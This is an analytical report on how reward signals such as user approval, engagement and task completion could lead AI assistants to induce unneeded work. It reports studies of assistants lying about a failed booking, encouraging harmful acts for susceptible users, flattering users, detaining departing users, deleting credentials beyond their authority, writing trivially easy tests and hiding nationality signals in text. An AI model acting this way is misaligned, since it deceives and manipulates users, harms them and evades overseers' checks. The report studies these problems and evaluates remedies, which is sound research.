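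In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant admits it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Talking her out of the trip is inducement even though it reduces demand, because a user who knew the tool had failed would probably book elsewhere.

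In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the model came to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Let encouragement raise a susceptible user's rating by b and lower an ordinary user's by a. A model that treats everyone alike changes its average rating by

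0.02b − 0.98a,

which is positive only if b is more than 49 times a. A model that can tell the groups apart gains 0.02b and loses nothing. If susceptible users are rare, the gain is smaller, but it is still a gain.

An assistant could recommend unneeded work in the same way, to users who seem unable to recognize it. A shop owner who writes that she knows nothing about servers reveals that she probably can't judge the advice, as did patients in the Chinese audit study who gave no sign of knowing about the medication. Testers who phrase their questions like engineers would then see the assistant recommend only the ten-minute change.

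Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies, but the assistant then discouraged bookings more often, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The trained models scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language.

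The main objection is that the researchers made up the users and decided that some would be gullible and would reward encouragement. They also admit that one of their four scenarios is unrealistic. Their experiments are good evidence that training finds exploitable raters if there are any, but they don't show how many real users rate that way.

### What real users approve of

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to sycophantic models and rate their answers. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise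 or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The 13% is the figure most relevant to engagement, but it is a stated intention, and nobody checked who came back. The comparison may also overstate the effect of flattery. In an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one assistant was told to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of being told off. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

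*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial that did include a neutral assistant. The trial randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The result in the title suggests that flattery could increase later use by making human interaction less attractive, which a single conversation can't show.

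Sycophancy does not necessarily induce demand, but these experiments fill part of the gap that Williams and colleagues left. They show that ordinary people give higher ratings to advice that worsens their judgement. A developer that trains on such ratings rewards the model for giving that advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which this probably happened. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

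OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

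User approval therefore served first as a training signal and then as a test of the result. Such a test is bad at catching the faults this training produces, because a model that has become better at pleasing people will also please the people in the test. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

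This episode is the best public evidence that approval signals have changed a widely used assistant, but it rests on OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to memory and to how recent the data was. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it didn't say how much usage patterns influenced its decision to release the update. The episode is therefore much better evidence about training on approval than about training on engagement.

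Tests of later models give some idea of how far developers can correct such behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026, for flattery, claims to be human, attempts to prolong conversations and similar faults. Each model answered 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT chats, and another model judged the answers. Grok's violation rate fell in 19 months from the highest, 67.3% of checks for Grok-3, to the lowest, 13.8% for Grok-4.7. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate. The Claude Opus models changed little during 2026 and ended at 28.6%, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at about 60%.

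The researchers chose messages that had caused older models to misbehave, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The messages are also small talk and personal matters, not requests for work. Still, large differences between models of similar ability suggest that the faults depend on developers' choices. Letting the models reason for longer before answering didn't help.

### Apps that detain departing users

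Companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners, have an interest in engagement because they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how six such apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then saying it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a tactic to keep the user talking, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or ignoring the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used such tactics.

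The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the polite farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective manipulative farewell was a teaser, in which the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. People who received it sent 3.60 more messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds. As far as the researchers could measure, they weren't enjoying themselves more. In a sample of people who wrote again after any of the manipulative farewells, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

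This comes close to inducing conversation itself, because people had said what they wanted and the app got them to do something else. But it may be a poor strategy for the company because, as on Chai, getting users to send more messages doesn't necessarily make them more loyal. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

It is unclear why the apps behave like this, so these farewells don't prove that the developers trained for them. Engagement training could produce such replies, but so could a system prompt, or a model that imitates clingy characters from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, although its developers had published a paper on selecting replies for engagement. This doesn't rule out engagement training as a cause, because the apps also differ in their models and characters, and Chai may have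 changed its methods after 2023.

### Offers of further help

Most people who use an assistant for work are more likely to get an answer that ends with an offer to do something else than to meet a companion chatbot that pressures them to stay. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists excessive follow-up questions and wordiness as a manipulative design called "interaction padding". Huang and colleagues call tactics that extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for "engagement hooks". Taken literally, that definition also covers an assistant that fixes an online shop's caching option and then mentions a security hole in the shop's payment software, though the underlying principle concerns conversations that may harm the user.

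The informed-client benchmark separates these cases better. An offer to repair the security hole informs the owner, while an offer to redesign her checkout induces demand if she accepts only because she assumes the assistant has found something wrong with it. If the assistant told her that the checkout works and that a redesign is a matter of taste, she could make an informed choice. A teaser about "one setting most shops get wrong" is worse than either offer because, as with the companion's farewell, she has to continue the conversation to find out whether doing so is worthwhile.

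Offers do have real advantages. Many users don't know what an assistant can do, and ignoring a sentence costs almost nothing. But an offer at the end of every answer tells the user nothing about her own case. Suppose that one website in ten has a second fault that justifies an audit. If the assistant offers an audit to everyone, an owner who receives the offer still has a one-in-ten chance of needing it. If it makes the offer to 90% of the owners who need an audit and 5% of those who don't, her chance on receiving it is

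0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%.

Outside researchers could measure this by giving an assistant many pairs of websites that differ only in whether a second fault exists, and counting its offers of further help. If the assistant makes them equally often in both cases, it is not basing them on need. Researchers couldn't tell from this test whether engagement training is responsible, because the assistant may have learned the habit from model answers whose writers like to end politely. To find out, the developer would have to train two versions that differ only in the training signal, and the result might depend on whether that signal also rewards the assistant for the user's later requests.

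### What developers say they optimise for

Developers reply that they don't pursue engagement for its own sake. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o episode. However, the Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out, so a written policy alone is a weak guarantee of how a model will behave.

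OpenAI also said in its August statement that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It often does, and the thirty-day results from Chai support this, since the users who stayed were disproportionately those who had received fewer bad replies. But the count doesn't distinguish an owner who returns with a new problem because the caching answer worked from one who returns every day for two weeks to finish a rebuild. OpenAI could separate them by checking whether returning users bring new tasks or continue old ones, and whether the old ones were necessary. The first check is fairly easy, but the second is hard, again because of the credence-good problem.

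Outsiders would need to see which reward signals a developer uses, how much each one counts, and how it chooses between finished versions. A list of signals alone would miss the third route, in which usage affects which version is released but never enters training. The most convincing evidence would be a version that raised usage or approval in an A/B test but that the developer rejected because it gave worse advice. OpenAI did the opposite in April 2025, but it has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. Records of the versions it has rejected would show whether it keeps that promise.

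## Task-completion reward and influence over the next request

A developer that keeps usage data out of training can still reward induced work. Task-completion reward is a training signal that scores an assistant for finishing the task a user gives it. It suits assistants that write code or operate other software, because a program can often check whether the code passes its tests or a booking exists. Unlike an engagement signal, which rewards any further message, it rewards a further request only if the assistant then carries it out.

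Whether task-completion reward favours inducement depends on where the tasks come from. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on a fixed list of 10,000 software bugs. The assistant can't add bugs to the list or make the next one easier, so it can raise its score only by fixing more of them. In a conversation, the owner of the slow online shop reads the first answer before deciding what to ask for next. If the assistant has told her that she needs a new host, she will probably ask it to move the site.

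### The path through the next request

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such influence using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from a decision to the things it affects, and from those to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to the reward. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence her clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may gain by recommending posts that upset her.

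For the shop owner, the chain is

first reply → her next request → reward for completing that request.

Task-completion reward gives an assistant an incentive to influence the user's next request only if its reply can affect that request and the reward for the next task is used to train that reply. If the tasks come from a fixed list, the reply can't affect what comes next. If each turn is scored alone, training adjusts the first reply using only the first turn's score, whatever the user asks for afterwards.

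The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Influence is of almost no use if the owner ignores most proposals. An arrow is also easy to overlook. Even when a score is for a single turn, the owner's next request is on the path to the reward if the rater reads the owner's next message before scoring. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a training method that uses a simulated user's next turn as a signal.

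The same assistant can therefore have different incentives under different training methods, a point Everitt, Ortega and colleagues made in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). Several recent methods do make the reward depend on how the user responds to the assistant's actions. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents on conversations in which user messages alternate with calls to software tools. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the agent talks to a simulated user that stays fixed while the agent learns, and the reward depends on the whole conversation.

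The agent may still have little to gain from changing what the user wants. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that benchmarks for such agents usually give the simulated user the full task at the start. The agent can influence which details the user mentions next, but if the reward depends on the original task, the agent gains nothing by persuading the user to want something else. The simulated users in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* can realise that they have a different need, though their instructions describe this as rare. More realistic simulated users would change their minds more often. If the reward depended on their new wishes, the agent would have an incentive to influence those wishes that it lacks in simpler simulations.

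### What the reward favours

Suppose that switching on the shop's caching option succeeds with probability 0.95, and that each of the rebuild's six stages independently succeeds with probability 0.9. The assistant attempts all six stages, even if an earlier one fails. If training awards one point for each completed request, the fix earns an expected 0.95 points and the rebuild earns 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If training instead awards one point for solving the original problem, and the site becomes fast only if all six stages succeed, the rebuild earns an expected 0.9⁶, or about 0.53 points.

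| Scoring rule | Caching fix | Six-stage rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| One point per completed request, added up | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| One point for solving the original problem | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| First turn only (the fix or stage one) | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Under the summed score, the rebuild would score higher even if each stage succeeded only 16% of the time, since 0.95/6 is about 0.158. In the earlier model, each extra stage now has a margin m of 0.9 points.

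Developers can discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every turn of delay. The rebuild is then worth

0.9(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵).

This falls below 0.95 only if γ is less than about 0.05, which means a point in the next turn counts for less than about a twentieth of a point now. Discounting steeply enough to remove the incentive is almost the same as scoring each turn alone.

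Scoring each turn alone gives the fix a slightly higher score than the first stage of the rebuild, but that order could easily reverse. The first stage is an audit, and an assistant seldom fails to produce an audit report. If it succeeds with probability 0.99, the audit scores higher than the fix. The assistant no longer gains from the five later stages, but the score still doesn't measure whether the user needed the audit.

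### Steering towards easier requests

The same path can reward an assistant for getting the user to ask for less. Suppose the shop's checkout occasionally loses an order, and the assistant would find the cause with probability 0.3. It could instead add a page that apologises and asks the customer to try again, which succeeds with probability 0.95. If the owner accepts this substitute with probability q, and the assistant otherwise works on the original fault, its expected score is

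0.3(1 − q) + 0.95q = 0.3 + 0.65q.

Any chance of acceptance raises the score, as long as making the suggestion costs nothing. If the owner would have hired a specialist had she known that the fault was fixable, the assistant has induced a smaller request. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their trained models talked users out of a trip after the booking tool had failed. A developer who watched only the completion rate would see an improvement. (If the fault loses one order a year, the apology page may be what an informed owner would choose anyway.)

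In the closest experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, programming problems described in ordinary language. The model first wrote test cases and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward over a whole sequence of actions, the model wrote tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. It earned high reward but did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back.

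The model made its next task easier because it would earn reward for completing that task. This is not inducement, because the model chose the tests itself and didn't have to persuade anyone. The researchers also started the model with a prompt to write incorrect solutions, to leave room for learning, and they think this subtly affected the course of training.

### How selection can restore the incentive

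Scoring each turn alone may not stop training from favoring models that influence the next request if the developer later chooses between models based on their longer-term results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can change their own future inputs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the training method keeps the learner from acting on it.

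One of their tests is a repeated game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 points a round, and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent that learns only from the current round should defect, and agents trained with the basic learning method almost always did. The researchers then trained many such agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, although each agent still learned only from its current reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

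An assistant that starts an unneeded audit likewise gives up a little reward now for a better request later. If a developer scored each turn alone, trained twenty versions, and released the one that completed the most tasks per user, that selection could favour a version that induces rebuilds. The developer would probably not notice this from the training reward, which does not include the next request.

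Krueger and colleagues also found a failure that required no selection. Q-learning, another standard method, settled on cooperation in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future reward. When an agent usually repeats its last move, its cooperative moves tend to follow other cooperative moves. It therefore earns more in the rounds when it cooperates, and Q-learning attributes the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

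Their remedy was to rotate the agents through copies of the game, so that when one agent invested in the next round, another agent got the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not in a simulation of news recommendation in which users became more interested in whatever they saw.

### Users whose wishes change

In the examples so far, the owner knows what she wants and the assistant misleads her about how to get it. An assistant can also change what she wants. After several conversations about modern shop designs, she may want the checkout redesign that she would have called a waste of money at the start.

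Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases by letting a person's evaluation of each action depend on their current state of mind, which the AI system can alter. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he believes them, he values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his evaluations at the time, converting him increases the total over any horizon longer than two steps.

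A shorter horizon removes the reward for this plan, but it doesn't prevent all undesirable influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click immediately and disappoints the user later. A system optimised only for the next click would tend to show it, whereas one with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. Scoring each turn alone could similarly favour an impressive audit report over a plain answer that would have kept the owner's trust.

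They also show that good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. A different story about the same numbers can make the change in Bob's preferences look desirable. The same problem arises with the shop owner's new wish for a redesign. She may have learned that customers abandon her checkout on small screens, or only that other shops look newer, but a reward for finishing the redesign would be the same in both cases.

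### What current agents do

The most direct measurements of unrequested work come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products with six underlying models in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each scenario had a harmless request that the agent could complete without exceeding its authority. In one, a user asked the agent to tidy a directory of five files, including two junk files and the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials.

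In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them when the prompt left this out. Across the main experiment, the rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% for the three products that let the agent proceed freely, and from 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

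These agents exceeded the request, but they didn't get the user to make a different one. Qu and colleagues treat the problem as separate from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want. Their results provide some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another. Its training was the same in both, so the products' rules on permission must account for the difference. Task-completion reward may have taught the model to keep going regardless, but the experiment can't show that.

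Extra work can also pass every test. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compared agents' changes to existing software with reference solutions. Larger Claude setups matched the reference solution's scope more often, while successful runs by Qwen models frequently exceeded it. A score based only on whether the tests pass is the same for a small change and a large one. Some other influence then determines how much work the agent does, as in the earlier model when m and c are both zero.

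An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask her or make an assumption. Task-completion reward favors asking if the improved chance of success outweighs the time taken. If any result that passes the check earns the point, the agent gains little by asking whether the owner would prefer a smaller change. OpenHands' low rates suggest that stopping to ask prevents much unwanted work, though the products may differ in other ways. However, when *Not Every User Says It All* removed part of the simulated users' answers before they reached the agent, asking more questions recovered little of the missing information. Training with these incomplete answers also worked no better for users whose answers were incomplete than training with complete answers.

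There is stronger evidence that some models act on how they expect to be scored. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses models that reason about the test they may be in and its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models contrasting beliefs to measure how far the pursuit of reward drives behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), examined models from different stages of OpenAI's o3 training. When these models could run commands, they searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of the samples from the tests for reward-seeking, and later versions searched more often than earlier ones.

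However, a model can be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that following every instruction earns the reward. An assistant might similarly recommend a rebuild because it wrongly expects a grader to prefer large projects. The advice might then take a while to change after the actual reward does.

None of these studies shows an assistant inducing requests because training rewarded it for completing tasks. They show separately that agents do unrequested work, that some agents look for the grader, and that a model in an artificial setting learns to make its next task easier. None of the experiments holds a user's needs fixed while letting her requests change in response to the assistant's advice.

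Researchers could run that experiment without access to a commercial model's training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* used open-weight models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Researchers could use similar models and simulate a shop owner whose site has a known fault and who usually accepts the assistant's next proposal. They would train one copy of a model on the number of requests completed and another on whether the site became fast, then count how many rebuilds each copy proposed to new simulated owners. If only the first copy learned to propose rebuilds, the reward would be the cause. The result might not carry over to larger models, but it would be much more relevant than another count of deleted files.

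### Changing the reward

Scoring each turn alone is the simplest remedy, but it fails to reward useful planning. An assistant asked to move a site should back it up first, even though the backup doesn't complete any part of the owner's request. If the backup gets no credit for the successful move, training won't encourage it. More selective methods are designed to keep that credit while removing the reward for influencing the user.

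*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving the user in the environment but removing her reactions from how reward is calculated. The paper calls part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The designer estimates how the delicate part would have developed under a default action. Training then scores each real action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

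In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because the objective lets it respond to such changes without giving it an incentive to cause them.

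In the shop example, the default could be a neutral report of the fault. Suppose 5% of owners would still ask for the remaining five stages after reading it. Training would then credit either first reply with 0.05 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.225 points for later work. The fix would score 0.95 + 0.225 = 1.175 points, and starting the rebuild would score 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125. Because both replies get the same credit for later stages, persuading more owners to want those stages would not increase the reward.

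The assistant can still learn to take a backup before a move, because the backup affects the work directly, not by influencing what the owner wants. But it is no longer rewarded for teaching her. Explaining caching may help her make better requests for years, but that benefit and the harm of misleading her are both left out of the training reward.

The method also needs a believable simulation of what the user would have asked for otherwise. Experiments alone generally can't establish the required effect beyond a single step. In a simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy or adding more than 15% to training time. But it didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the system recommended topics at random.

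Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) instead trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the shop, the overseer could approve of the backup because it protects the move, and reject the audit because the fault is already known. Completing stage six would not raise the score of the reply that first proposed the rebuild.

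In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same scores for each step. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests. Training didn't encourage it to write easy tests, because the reward for the program didn't affect the training of the test-writing step.

Under MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome of the model's actions. In another of the researchers' experiments, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality useful for predicting the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, while MONA prevented this. The hidden signals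 returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model went on to make. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the problem that MONA eventually becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again as approval depends more on outcomes.

MONA also depends on the overseer's ability to judge a single reply. If the overseer approves a six-stage plan because it looks more professional, restricting the horizon won't help. An overseer who can't see the server's settings has much the same credence-good problem as the owner. The method's protection also excludes plans that work but that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring. They are concerned with future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but an owner who can't evaluate a plan for her website is already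 in that position.

The most natural remedy for task-completion reward is to score the assistant against the user's original need. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for the recommendation system, which would be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user's original preferences predicts. In the shop example, training would award the point if the site became fast, however many requests the owner made along the way. This preserves long-term planning towards that goal, so making a backup can earn credit when the move succeeds.

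The advantage of 0.95 over 0.53 partly reflects the assumption that the assistant can't retry a failed stage. With up to three attempts at each, and a 0.9 chance of success every time, a stage succeeds with probability 0.999 and the whole rebuild with probability 0.999⁶, or about 0.994. The rebuild then beats the fix again, because the score ignores the owner's time and money. A small charge for each piece of work restores the order. At 0.01 points each, the fix is worth 0.94 and the rebuild about 0.934. (Too large a charge would encourage the assistant to skip the testing.)

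The other difficulty is that people have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can lock her into them, even pushing her back to them after she has reconsidered. If the assistant finds a security hole while working on the slow site, a reward for speed alone gives it no credit for mentioning or repairing it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either could allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many situations.

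A developer could allow some changes by having a judge, perhaps a separate adviser model, decide whether the owner would have added the request if she had known the facts. This would turn the informed-client benchmark into a training score. The judge's task is easy in a simulated shop, because the developer planted the fault and knows which repairs it justifies. With real shops, somebody has to diagnose the site behind each conversation before scoring it, and training might use thousands of conversations.

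## Trained habits of recommending more

Whoever scores an assistant against what an informed owner would want has to know what such an owner would want, and experts are often sincerely wrong about this. Some doctors and financial advisers recommend unneeded services because they believe in them, even when they gain nothing by it. Training could give an assistant a similar tendency.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

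*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) compared the personal investments of 3,276 advisers with those of 488,263 clients, using trading records from two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. The advisers bought much the same funds for themselves as their clients held. This suggests that self-interest doesn't fully explain their expensive advice, even though they earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients first. Passive funds, which track an index cheaply, made up 1.5% of clients' holdings and 1.2% of advisers'. Annual fund fees averaged 2.36% for clients and 2.43% for advisers. After all costs and rebates, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year.

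Advisers who left the industry kept buying actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type, even though they no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests that they had not been buying bad funds just to persuade clients to do the same. Advisers still in the industry would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more per year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, and an adviser who bought funds only to persuade clients would have no reason to choose worse ones than theirs.

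The advisers' beliefs affected their clients' investments. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry, the share of his former clients' purchases that matched the new adviser's own purchases more than quadrupled, from about 1%. Clients whose advisers had personal portfolios in the worst-performing tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers were in the best-performing tenth.

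This comparison can also expose self-interest. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents selling their own homes leave them on the market longer and get higher prices than when they sell clients' homes.

Doctors' beliefs seem to matter on a larger scale. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked American cardiologists and primary care physicians how they would treat several hypothetical patients, and asked older patients what care they would want. For one hypothetical patient, a 75-year-old with severe heart failure, professional guidelines advised against an implanted defibrillator, but 62% of the cardiologists said they would recommend it at least most of the time.

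The researchers classified about a quarter of the physicians as "cowboys", who consistently recommended more intensive care than the guidelines supported. They then compared the survey answers with Medicare spending in 74 regions. Where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher, spending in the last two years of life was about 12% higher. Four measures of how physicians said they would treat patients accounted for 62% of the regional variation in this spending, while patients' wishes alone accounted for 20%. Heart attack patients in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive a year.

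Cutler and colleagues estimate that beliefs without clinical support explain 35% of end-of-life spending and 12% of all Medicare spending in these regions, though they call the calculation conjectural. Only 9% of the physicians said their practice's finances had at least sometimes led them to intervene, and those with more capitated patients were no less likely to be cowboys. But the researchers attributed to belief whatever their measures of money and organisation did not explain, so their estimates could include some financial influence. Physicians working alone or with one partner, for example, were considerably more likely to be cowboys than those in larger groups.

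We can add such beliefs to the earlier model of the inducing expert. Suppose he sincerely thinks that the client needs b more services than she really does. His conscience then troubles him only when he departs from b, so his net benefit is

U(i) = m·i − c·(i − b)²/2,

and he chooses

i* = b + m/c.

With a margin of 40, a conscience parameter of 20 and a b of 2, he recommends four unneeded services. Banning commissions reduces this to two. Keeping the commission but doubling his conscience parameter reduces it to three. Of the possible changes to m and c, only a negative margin, which pays him to do less than he thinks right, gets an honest believer below two.

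Financial incentives can still explain why such beliefs are common. Linnainmaa and colleagues note that a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in the expensive advice they give. They doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers were franchisees whom the firms hardly screened. A developer could similarly keep a model whose habits happen to be profitable without training it to make money.

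### How a model could acquire the habit

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who sell the services they describe. A web designer is more likely to write about a rebuild she did than about a site she left alone. If most pages about slow websites describe large projects, a model will tend to propose large projects.

The best evidence that models pick up professional priorities comes from *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5-mini, a survey that 137 physicians had answered in 2017 about which preventive services they would discuss with two patients. The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. Models that reason before answering resembled the physicians more closely than the others. However, the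 researchers prompted the models to answer as physicians and follow the 2017 guidelines, which would produce some resemblance anyway.

Training text may also lead a model to give some harms more weight than others. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for care the patients didn't need. The models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The paper suggests that addiction and overdose are vivid and prominent in training text, while the harms of a needless scan, such as radiation and worrying incidental findings, are spread out and delayed. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment didn't vary the training text.

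Later training on people's preferences can add to the habit through length bias. Developers often train reward models on raters' choices between two answers. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is an answer's score. Suppose that raters unwittingly give an answer 0.3 points for every extra 100 words. The caching answer takes 60 words and the plan for a rebuild takes 600, so the plan starts 1.62 points ahead. The caching answer scores higher only if it is so much better that raters would choose it in about 83% of comparisons between equally long answers.

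In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues rewarded a model for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had achieved. Researchers have since tried several ways to correct for length, such as estimating how much of a score is due to length and subtracting it, or training a reward model to score length and quality separately and then using only the quality score.

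These corrections address the length of a response, not the amount of work it recommends. "Rebuild the site on a new host" is shorter than directions for finding the caching option. A reward model that ignores length can therefore still score the rebuild higher if raters think large projects look more professional. A strong penalty on length could also discourage a necessary explanation of a security hole.

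Training for caution can have a similar effect. Suppose a rater deducts 100 points when an answer misses a serious illness and 1 point when it sends a healthy person to a doctor. A model trained on these scores should refer anyone whose risk of serious illness is above 1/101, or about 1%. If a missed illness is only 20 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold should be 1/21, or nearly 5%, and the model needlessly refers everyone whose risk lies between the two. Raters may well overweight missed illnesses in this way, because a missed heart attack is easy to imagine, while the crowding that needless visits cause isn't visible in any single answer.

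### Over-testing and under-treatment

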